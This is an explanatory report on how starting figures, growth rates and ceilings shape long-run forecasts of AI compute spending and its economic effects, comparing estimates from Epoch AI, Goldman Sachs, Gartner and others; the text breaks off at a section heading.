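# How starting assumptions shape long-run forecasts of AI compute and its economic effects

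## What a long-run AI compute forecast is made of

A long-run AI compute forecast estimates how much computation AI developers will use ten or more years ahead, what it will cost and, usually, how it will affect the economy. Economists use such forecasts to study growth and wages, and people who work on AI safety use them to judge how much time they have. The forecasts focus on computation because it predicts a model's ability unusually well. Regularities known as scaling laws relate a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it.

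In most of these forecasts, the forecaster chooses starting figures and near-term growth rates, called the base forecast, and projects them forward to a target date. The number of years between making the forecast and that date is the forecast's horizon. Two careful people can agree on the method and still produce forecasts that differ by decades, or by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because they started from different figures.

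### The quantities

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 in a year. At that speed, three or four H100s could train GPT-3 in a year, though chips run below their rated speed in real training runs.

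Training compute refers to a single model, while the compute stock is the total capacity installed at a given time. Analysts usually count the stock in H100-equivalents. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. That database counts chips on delivery, which can be some time before anyone switches them on, and does not subtract retired chips. *GATE* subtracts about 30% of the stock each year. Subtracting these losses makes little difference while purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, as they have lately, because it lowers the stock by only about a quarter. If purchases grew only 25% a year for a long time, it would lower the stock by more than half.

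Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centers and power supply. It is easy to confuse with compute spending. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes, so their compute spending is largely rent on chips already included in the cloud companies' capital expenditure. A forecaster who adds the two together counts the same chips twice. Chip prices alone also understate capital expenditure, because they leave out servers, networking and buildings.

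Price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about 49% a year since 2023, based on the rated speeds and inflation-adjusted purchase prices of the chips that buyers chose each quarter.

The last quantity, algorithmic progress, is the hardest to observe. It is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If better methods let a developer match last year's model with a third of the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has risen threefold. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), guesses that efficiency rises tenfold a year, with a very wide margin of error, and thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data. That makes the standard label "algorithmic" slightly misleading.

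### The identity

These pieces fit together in one line, which Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, applied to the largest training run:

effective compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods since a reference year, when efficiency is set to 1. Davidson uses 2020, so a training run of 10^30 effective FLOP would have needed 10^30 actual FLOP with 2020 methods. Effective-compute figures with different reference years are comparable only after conversion to the same year.

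Because the three terms multiply, their yearly growth factors do too, which gives a quick check on published numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.49 for price-performance gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. The figures cover different periods, so the match is partly luck, but a base forecast whose parts missed its total by a wide margin would need an explanation. If Ho's guess of tenfold yearly growth from algorithms is included, effective compute would grow roughly 50-fold a year.

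The identity has no separate term for training time because this report takes "dollars spent" to mean payment for chip time, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. If "dollars spent" meant the price of the cluster, a longer run would cost nothing extra and time would have to be a fourth factor, as it is in the comparison of forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Epoch AI splits the growth of training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). At those rates, a forecast that used the cluster's price and left out time would underestimate five years of growth by a factor of about eight.

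The identity is true by definition, but forecasting each term separately assumes that the terms are independent. Ho describes an experiment in which replacing an LSTM, an older network design, with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. If gains generally grow with scale like this, a forecaster who lowers the spending figure should also lower the efficiency figure, but few do. Applying the identity to the whole compute stock is also complicated, because a better algorithm improves every installed chip at once, while a better chip design helps only chips not yet bought. *GATE* accounts for this difference explicitly.

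### Where the economy attaches

To get from effective compute to economic output, a forecaster needs a further assumption, usually a curve that links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, a training run of 10^32 effective FLOP yields AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and a run of 10^36 yields AI that can perform all of them. *GATE* uses a curve that stays flat up to a threshold, after which each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points. If Davidson's two points were joined in this way, each tenfold rise would add 20 points, and a twofold error in effective compute would change the share of tasks AI can do by about 6 points.

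A forecast gets from tasks to output with a production function, the economist's formula for what an economy makes from its inputs. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) gives the simplest version, for a world in which machines can do any human work: Y = A F(K, L + M). Output Y depends on technology A, capital K, and labor L plus machines M, where M is AI compute and robots. Because M is added to L, compute counts as extra workers. The number of extra workers depends on how much compute is left for running models after training them, so a forecast of economic effects needs the total compute stock as well as the size of the largest training run.

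Economic output also affects the first term of the identity, because it funds the spending on compute. In Davidson's model, if automation raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, growth in spending on the largest training run also rises by 4 percentage points. An error in the automation curve therefore causes an error in forecast spending some years later.

### Level, growth rate and ceiling

A forecaster needs up to three numbers for each term in the identity. The starting level is the term's value in the first year of the projection, such as the dollars spent on AI chips in 2026. The growth rate is the factor by which the term multiplies each year, written as "4x" if it quadruples. The ceiling is an upper limit, and many forecasts leave it unstated, which amounts to assuming there is no limit.

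Several limits can constrain the growth of AI compute. Davidson caps spending on a single training run at about 1% of world GDP. A run also cannot use more than all of the world's AI chips, so growth from using a larger share of them must eventually end. Epoch AI argues that training for longer than about nine months is not worthwhile, a limit that frontier systems would reach around 2027 on the current trend. Financing can limit growth before any of these do. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the capital expenditure of five large cloud companies on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. *GATE* sets a much more distant limit on usable computation, 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because chips give off heat and the Earth can shed only so much of it.

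How growth slows near a limit matters nearly as much as where the limit is. A forecaster might let a quantity grow at full speed until it hits the limit. *GATE* instead slows the growth of hardware and software efficiency as each nears its limit. The growth rate is proportional to the distance left on a log scale, so halfway to the limit it is half the unhindered rate. Suppose price-performance can improve 1,000-fold and would otherwise grow 49% a year. At full speed, it would reach the limit in about 17 years. Under the *GATE* formula, with the unhindered rate held constant, it would have improved only about 80-fold by then, even though both forecasters could report the same starting level, growth rate and limit.

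### How two forecasts drift apart

Leave ceilings aside for a moment. Forecast A starts at level A₀ and multiplies by a each year, so after t years it stands at A₀ × aᵗ. Forecast B does the same with B₀ and b. Divide one by the other and take logarithms:

log(A/B) = log(A₀/B₀) + t × (log a − log b)

The first term on the right is constant, so forecasters who agree on growth but differ twofold on the starting level will still differ twofold after ten years or fifty. The second term grows every year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending has been growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. If two forecasts start at the same level and grow at these rates, the higher one is a third larger after one year, about 4 times as large after five, about 18 times after ten and more than 300 times after twenty.

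A twofold disagreement about the starting level therefore matters more than this disagreement about growth for only about the first two and a half years. If the forecaster with the lower starting level assumes faster growth, the two paths cross at that point, and anyone who compares them only there will think the forecasters agree.

Several small differences in assumptions can also produce a large gap between forecasts. Suppose A's yearly growth factors for spending, price-performance and algorithms are each 10% higher than B's. A's yearly growth factor for effective compute is then 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33 times B's, and after ten years the forecasts are 17-fold apart. Real forecasts have missed yearly growth by a factor of more than 1.33. Two well-known models projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and a later estimate put it at 10.7-fold.

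A shared ceiling can eventually close the gap between forecasts with different growth rates. If two forecasts start from the same level and have the same hard ceiling 1,000 times higher, the one growing 4x a year reaches it after five years, when the one growing 3x a year is about fourfold behind. The slower one reaches the ceiling 16 months later, which closes the gap. If the ceilings differ, the final gap is the ratio between them, whatever the starting levels and growth rates were. Over a long enough horizon, the ceiling can therefore be the only assumption that matters. But a ceiling on one term does not stop the others from growing. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then by 0.4 once the largest run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips.

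### The same error in years

Safety planners mostly want a date, so they need the time it takes to reach a target: t = log(target/starting level) / log(growth rate). Davidson uses this calculation to estimate how long AI will take to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing 100%. Before allowing for AI that speeds up its own development, he gets eight years, because the gap is four orders of magnitude and growth averages half an order a year.

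An error in the starting level changes how much growth is needed to reach a given threshold, but not the growth rate. If the true level is twice the assumed one, the threshold is reached one doubling time earlier, which is log 2 / log(annual growth factor) years. That is half a year if growth is 4x a year and a little over three years if it is 25% a year.

| Growth per year | Date shift from a twofold level error | Date shift from a tenfold level error | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
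|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 3x | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.49x | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| 1.25x | 3.1 years | 10 years | 31 years |

An error in the growth rate changes the time needed to reach any target by the same percentage. If compute grows 3x a year instead of 4x, every target takes 26% longer to reach. The two rates give quantities that differ 18-fold after ten years, but they reach 1,000 times today's level 16 months apart. Both comparisons are correct, but a reader who sees only one will get a poor idea of how far apart the forecasters are.

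When growth starts fast and then slows, the effect of an error in the starting level depends on what triggers the slowdown. If growth slows at a fixed calendar date, for example because a forecaster assumes that the investment boom ends in 2030, a twofold error moves the date of any later target by three years instead of six months, because growth is slower by then. If growth slows when the quantity reaches a certain size, a path that starts twice as high slows half a year sooner, and all later dates shift by the same half year. If the target lies above a hard ceiling, the forecast never reaches it.

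The work follows a fairly fixed order. A forecaster chooses the starting figures, projects spending and costs up to whatever ceilings apply, and works out the economic effects. The forecaster then changes the starting assumptions to see which of them affect the result, updates the forecast as new figures arrive, and finds out why other forecasts disagree. It is sensible to finish these steps before asking how much of a safety plan to base on the forecast.

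## Choosing the starting figures

Published estimates of world spending on AI computing in 2026 range from about $490 billion to $1.56 trillion, mostly because the publishers count different things. An error in the starting level shifts every later date in a forecast, so it is worth checking what a figure includes before projecting it.

The right starting figure depends on the question. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Forecasting when developers will cross such a threshold requires the cost of the largest single training run. Forecasting how fast one developer can do research requires that developer's total spending on compute, and forecasting wages or output requires the world's compute stock.

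### What each kind of figure leaves out

Company guidance is the spending that a company tells its investors to expect. At the end of October 2026, guidance for the year was about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion. These figures are fairly firm, since the four companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September.

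Guidance is an imperfect measure of AI spending, though, because it includes spending on other things and the four-company total omits every other buyer. It covers all of a company's capital expenditure, which for Amazon includes warehouses. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that the company spent in the third quarter, and not all of AWS is AI. Among the omitted buyers, *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article from the German investor site aktiencheck, lists $92.5 billion for Oracle, $85.6 billion for SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI), $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius. Together they add a third to the total, though Oracle's figure is for a fiscal year that ends in May 2027.

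Leases also make spending harder to measure. Accountants treat a finance lease, a long lease that resembles a purchase, as capital expenditure, but some tallies leave it out. Fitzgerald includes finance leases and gets over $210 billion for the four companies' third quarter. Another aktiencheck article, *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, gives about $203 billion, and leases probably explain most of the gap. Meta also owns a 20% share of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Meta's guidance leaves out its partners' 80%, about $33 billion, even though that money also pays for construction.

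Capital spending guidance also reflects both the price of equipment and the quantity bought. In *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce attributed roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's outlook, then $190 billion, to rising component costs, so that $25 billion buys no extra computation.

Analyst consensus, the average of Wall Street's forecasts, extends further ahead than company guidance. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion in 2026 for the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. The consensus then rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Analysts may expect a plateau, but because companies rarely give guidance more than a year ahead, the later figures may mostly be the previous year's number carried forward. The 2026 and 2027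 levels are usable as starting figures, but the flat path after them is a separate assumption that a forecaster should have a reason to adopt.

Chip sales measure what buyers have already bought. According to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, NVIDIA's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion. The other 44% came from AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses, and hyperscaler guidance leaves out many of these. But NVIDIA's revenue excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, as well as buildings and power plants.

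### Who holds the world's compute

Starting from a measured compute stock avoids most problems with prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running yet. About 16 million were in use if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. Even if the sales estimate is exactly right, the shorter delay gives a world operating stock a third larger than the longer one.

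| Company | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Owned, before any installation delay; about half serves its cloud business |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Owned, before any installation delay; shared between AI models and uses such as ranking ads |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | Mostly rented, partly from Google |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Mostly in its own data centers |

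The rows overlap because chips that Anthropic rents from Google also count as Google's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together account for 20–30% of the operating stock. Adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the share under half. A forecaster who used the whole stock as the starting level for frontier AI would overestimate it by at least a factor of two. One who scaled up from OpenAI alone to the whole stock would have to multiply by seven to ten.

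The OpenAI estimate is a good example of how to audit a figure, because it can be checked against spending. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it rents could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the chips' power ratings. Press reports say OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. If its stock grew steadily from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it averaged about 900,000, so OpenAI paid about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, a believable rental price. Both methods miss the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add 25%.

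Rental prices vary too much for the second route to work alone. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of Colossus 2. Ignoring the Colossus 2 part, the maximum payment comes to $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, nearly three times what OpenAI seems to have paid.

A compute stock does not show how heavily the chips are used or what their owners paid for them, and estimates of it appear months late.

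### One training run or the whole compute bill

In discussions of AI safety, people quote the cost of one training run more than any other figure, and it is also the easiest to misuse. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. OpenAI's total compute bill for 2024 was about $7 billion, over 17 times as much.

Press reports on that bill list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute, which adds up to only $5.8 billion. The shortfall arises because OpenAI was amortizing its research compute (spreading the cost over several years), so the $1 billion was only the part charged to 2024. Epoch AI puts all research and development compute at around $5 billion, which implies that OpenAI bought about $2 billion of research compute that year.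 Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when someone will spend $100 billion on a single training run, and assumes that the cost of a run grows 3.5-fold a year, the recent trend. The cost would reach $100 billion in nearly four and a half years if it starts at $400 million, but in a little over two if it starts at $7 billion. At 25% growth a year, the same difference in starting figures would move the date by almost 13 years.

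Multiplying run costs by 17 does not solve the problem, because the ratio changes. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster tracking OpenAI's flagship training runs would have recorded a fall in a year when the company's compute spending more than doubled. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that its compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion.

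Compute thresholds apply to the training run. The cost of the run is also closer to the cost of catching up because, as Epoch AI points out, a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier can skip much of the exploration. The full cost of the research is a better measure of what it takes to reach the frontier first.

### How Goldman Sachs gets from NVIDIA's revenue to $7.6 trillion

Most published totals come without the calculations behind them. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, is an exception. Its baseline has AI capital expenditure of $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, for a total of $7.6 trillion over the six years.

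Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's estimates of NVIDIA's future data-center revenue, as of March 3, 2026. They assume that NVIDIA receives 75% of all spending on compute, so they divide its revenue by 0.75 to get the total. They treat all of that compute as NVIDIA VR200 chips, at $80,500 each including a share of the surrounding server. Each chip draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 after multiplying by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads. Data centers cost $15 million per megawatt, and new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt. Existing buildings provide 15% of the space in 2026, rising to 30% in 2031, and they assign no cost to it.

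With these inputs, a reader can roughly rebuild the 2026 figure for a single chip:

| Item | Calculation | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and share of server | | $80,500 |
| Data center | 3.6 kW × $15,000 per kW × 85% | $45,900 |
| Power supply | 3.6 kW × $2,500 per kW | $9,000 |
| Total | | $135,400 |

At this price, $765 billion pays for about 5.7 million chips drawing 20 gigawatts. The chips and servers cost $455 billion, which implies about $340 billion of NVIDIA revenue. (Charging the building cost on the chip's own 3 kilowatts would make the total per chip about 6% lower.)

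The reconstructed total depends heavily on the anchor, because each extra dollar of expected NVIDIA revenue adds about $2.24. It also depends on the assumption that NVIDIA receives 75% of compute spending. A lower share would raise the total, since the same revenue would imply a larger market. At 65%, the 2026 figure would be nearly $120 billion higher. NVIDIA's third-quarter revenue was already running at $430 billion a year, so the March anchor is probably out of date.

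Steady growth from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion would give a six-year total of about $6.9 trillion. The baseline total is $7.6 trillion, so most of the growth must come early. A forecast that takes only the two endpoints and assumes steady growth between them would understate the total by about $700 billion.

Lee and Greenbaum then vary four assumptions. They call the useful life of chips the most influential, and test lives from three to seven years. However, their test measures yearly depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads a purchase over its useful life. A $50,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over five years, $16,700 over three and $7,100 over seven, but the buyer pays $50,000 in every case. Chip life changes actual spending by changing how often owners replace their chips. An owner who keeps a fleet at constant size replaces a quarter of it each year if chips last four years and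 a sixth if they last six. Lee and Greenbaum think such shifts could move multiyear totals by hundreds of billions of dollars. This is plausible, but they cannot show it directly with their baseline, because NVIDIA's expected revenue already includes whatever replacement sales the analysts assumed.

The evidence on chip life is mixed. NVIDIA brings out a new design every year, which pushes owners to replace old chips early. But rents for the older A100 and H100 remain high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Lee and Greenbaum note that these high rents may only reflect the current shortage. The 30% annual loss in Epoch AI's *GATE* model corresponds to an average life of just over three years.

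For data centers, they test costs from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt. Traditional cloud facilities cost about $10 million per megawatt, and estimates for next-generation AI facilities range from $15 million to $20 million. In the reconstruction above, replacing the baseline with either end of the tested range changes the 2026 total by about 9%, or $70 billion, and the six-year total by roughly $650 billion.

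Lee and Greenbaum discuss the mix of chips and the effect of delays mostly in qualitative terms. NVIDIA keeps about 75% of its data-center chip revenue as gross margin, far more than other suppliers, so a shift to custom chips would make computation cheaper. If buyers need a fixed amount of computation, total spending falls. If they respond by using more, spending stays about the same and the savings go to different companies. The baseline leans toward the second case. Delays in getting power, permits and equipment mainly postpone spending, unless so many projects stall that investors begin to doubt the demand. Lee and Greenbaum think current conditions are closer to postponement, "though the buffer is not wide".

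Lee and Greenbaum found three much-discussed factors unimportant for the total: the split between training and inference, the amount and price of memory, and whether data centers generate their own power. Power supply is about 7% of the cost per chip, so even doubling its price would add only about 7% to that cost. Memory is harder to dismiss when choosing a starting figure. They expect memory prices to come back down, which may be right over six years, but the starting figure comes from a single year. If that year is 2026, when memory was scarce, the figure will include the higher prices caused by the shortage.

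Lee and Greenbaum explicitly describe their work as a framework of scenarios, not a forecast. They derived the baseline from other people's forecasts of one company's sales, so citing it as "Goldman Sachs predicts $7.6 trillion" gives it more authority than they claim for it.

### The published totals side by side

Many of the full forecasts are for paying clients, so the headline figures often circulate through the press. Mathur's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* gives the latest table from the research firm Gartner. 鉅亨網's *AI投資邁入Stage 4*, a Taiwanese report, gives Citi's numbers, and the Russian business magazine Инк gives JPMorgan's. EconoTimes reports the figures of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, in *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) and TrendForce's in *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed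 $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes The New York Times on figures from the research firm IDC. UBS published its own in *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*.

| Publisher and date | What it counts | Coverage | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, Nov 2026 | AI infrastructure, including devices | World | $1.56tn in 2026; $2.40tn in 2027 |
| Gartner, Nov 2026 | AI servers | World | $528bn in 2026; $957bn in 2027 |
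| TrendForce, Oct 2026 | AI servers | World | $479bn in 2026; nearly $920bn in 2027 |
| TrendForce, Oct 2026 | All capital expenditure | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | $957bn in 2026; over $1.5tn in 2027 |
| Citi, July 2026 | Data-center capital expenditure | Five cloud companies | $731bn in 2026; $1.16tn in 2028 |
| Citi, July 2026 | AI capital expenditure | World | $490bn in 2026; $8.9tn in total, 2026–2030 |
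| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | Chips, data centers and power | World | $765bn in 2026; $1.6tn in 2031; $7.6tn in total, 2026–2031 |
| JPMorgan, June 2026 | AI infrastructure | World | $5.5tn in total to 2030 |
| UBS, Nov 2025 | AI capital expenditure | World | $571bn in 2026; $1.3tn in 2030 |
| SemiAnalysis, Nov 2026 | AI accelerator chips | World | $758bn in 2028; $923bn in 2030 |
| IDC, 2026 | AI infrastructure | World | $318bn in 2025; over $1tn in 2029 |

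The widest gap almost certainly comes from different definitions. For 2025, Gartner (2026) puts AI infrastructure at $976 billion, three times IDC's figure under the same name. Gartner's category includes AI servers, networks, processors, rented capacity and devices. Gartner (2026) expects servers to make up $528 billion of its 2026 total and rented capacity only $42 billion. That leaves nearly $1 trillion for networks, processors and devices, and the devices presumably include phones and PCs that can run AI. If the processor line covers chips that end up inside the servers, the total counts them twice. InfoCom's *Οι δαπάνες για data centres αναμένεται να ξεπεράσουν το $1 τρισ* (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro expects all data-center spending, AI or not, to pass $1 trillion in 2026. Gartner's total for that year is well above $1 trillion. Gartner and TrendForce differ by only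 10% on AI servers in 2026, where they count the same thing.

The company totals are also consistent once they cover the same companies. Guidance from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta adds up to about $730 billion, and adding Oracle brings the total to $822 billion. That leaves $135 billion of TrendForce's $957 billion for ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

Cumulative totals depend heavily on the years covered. The consultancy PwC estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $31 trillion through 2050 (Ruberry, 2026, *Global AI infrastructure spending could top $31T, PwC estimates*). That is four times the Goldman Sachs total, but over 25 years it averages $1.24 trillion a year, against $1.27 trillion for Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion could lead to a worse mistake. Инк presents it as a cumulative total, but TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026) could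 be read as giving spending for 2030 alone. A forecaster who read it that way would start with a figure about four times too high.

Some differences remain. Without 2031, the Goldman Sachs baseline is about $6 trillion for 2026–2030, fairly close to JPMorgan's figure, while Citi's is $8.9 trillion. No difference in definition obviously explains the $3 trillion gap, so the forecasters seem to disagree about how much companies will build. Citi's own figures are also hard to combine. Its $490 billion for the whole world in 2026 is less than its $731 billion for five companies, and reaching $8.9 trillion from $490 billion would take an average of $2.1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The $490 billion figure may be older than the others or use a narrower definition of AI. Either way, a projection that reaches $8.9 trillion should not start from it.

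Using the same definition for two forecasts can change which one is higher. UBS's $1.3 trillion for 2030 is higher than SemiAnalysis's $923 billion, but SemiAnalysis counts only chips. In the Goldman Sachs inputs for that year, buildings and power add about 60 cents to each dollar of compute hardware. At that ratio, SemiAnalysis's figure implies a total of nearly $1.5 trillion, and more once servers are included. Part of the gap between that total and UBS's figure reflects a year of revisions since UBS published.

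### What the publishers have at stake

Nearly everyone who publishes these numbers has a financial interest in them. After publishing its forecast, UBS advised investors who hold too few AI stocks to buy more. Banks earn fees for arranging loans and bonds, and JPMorgan expects debt to finance $4.1 trillion of the $5.5 trillion it forecasts. NVIDIA's interim chief, Colette Kress, has predicted that the five largest hyperscalers will spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, somewhat above the analyst consensus, and NVIDIA would receive a good part of that spending. SemiAnalysis sells its dataset, the *Accelerator & HBM Model*, which hyperscalers, chip suppliers and investors all use.

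These interests do not all push forecasts upward. In its latest forecast, SemiAnalysis cut its 2030 figure by 40%. Gartner sells research to technology companies, yet Gartner (2026) compared spending with the revenue needed to justify it and warned that owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. Companies giving guidance face pressure in both directions, since customers want to hear that capacity is coming and shareholders have begun to punish the expense. Subtracting a standard discount for bias is therefore less safe than preferring figures that the publisher would face serious consequences for getting wrong, such as audited past spending, and checking them against a source with different interests.

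### A checklist for a starting figure

1. Name the quantity that the question needs: one training run, one developer's compute bill, world spending in a year, or the world's compute stock.
2. List the buyers the figure covers. If it covers only the large US cloud companies, estimate the rest.
3. List the items: chips, servers, networks, buildings, power, devices. Remove whatever is not AI, and look for chips that appear twice.
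4. Find out whether the money is a purchase, a rent or an accounting charge, and never add rent to the landlord's purchases.
5. Write down the exact period, including whether it is a calendar or fiscal year and whether the figure is for one year or several.
6. Trace the figure to its first publisher and record the date of the underlying data, which may be months older than the headline.
7. Separate price from quantity. If prices were unusually high that year, estimate what the same equipment would cost in a normal one.
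8. Rebuild the figure by a second route, such as power capacity or chip sales. If the two results are more than about a quarter apart, look for a missing item before blaming either source.
9. Keep a low and a high value as well as the best guess, and carry all three into the projection.

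## Projecting compute spending and compute costs

To extend a starting figure into the future, a forecaster projects how much buyers will spend on compute and how much compute each dollar will buy. Most errors in spending projections come from misjudging when growth will slow and how fast spending will grow after that. Cost projections are more often wrong because of unclear definitions. People use "the cost of AI" to mean both the price of a computation, which is falling, and the price of the most advanced model, which is rising.

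### Constant growth and OpenAI's 2018 trend

The simplest projection assumes a constant growth rate. This suits a quantity whose growth leads to more growth, as happens with compute when better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. But if growth slows, the projection will be too high.

In 2018 OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year, and had grown 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

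Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers counted the operations in one pass through the network and multiplied by the number of passes. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the two methods agree to within 10%. The researchers aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and an error that size matters little over a 300,000-fold range. Their choice of systems matters more, since they picked famous results that used a lot of compute for their time. If the last system had used a tenth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time calculated from the endpoints would be about 4.2 months, or a little over sevenfold growth a year.

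OpenAI expected cost and physics to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident of a slowdown in the short term. In July 2018, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* argued that experiments would soon become unaffordable if they kept growing this fast.

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put dates on that objection in *AI and Compute*. They calculated that, at Google's cloud prices, a training run on the trend line would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, $13.25 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by June 2026. Cheaper chips would delay the last date only to November 2026 if the computation a dollar bought doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within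 two or three years, if it had not broken already.

That was correct. In 2020, GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. By October 2024, a training run on the trend line would have cost about $450 billion, over a thousand times as much as GPT-4.5's final training run.

Compute nevertheless kept growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, from 2022, estimates that compute has doubled every six months since the start of deep learning, or grown fourfold a year, and later measurements show four- to fivefold annual growth. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to depend more on algorithms and less on adding compute. Anyone who concluded from this that the compute boom was nearly over would have missed most of it. Proving that a growth rate cannot last sets a latest date for when it must change, but doesn't establish the rate afterwards, which may apply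 to most of a ten-year forecast.

Estimates of past growth in training costs depend on which systems are counted. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* gives cost growth of 0.51 orders of magnitude a year (3.2x) for all systems from 2009 to 2022, but only 0.2 (1.6x) for large-scale systems from late 2015. Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5x a year, so a forecaster who chose the large-scale sample in 2022 because it seemed more relevant to the frontier would have badly underestimated growth.

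### Growth up to a ceiling

A forecaster who caps spending has to decide what sets the cap and what happens after spending reaches it. If the cap is a share of GDP, like Davidson's 1%, spending then grows with the economy, and compute grows faster than spending because chips keep improving. With 3% economic growth and price-performance rising 30% a year, compute would grow 34% a year and double every 2.4 years. Epoch AI's 2022 projection includes a slow phase of this kind after a period of fast growth.

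The supply of chips may limit any one company's growth sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

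### Growth slowed by construction times

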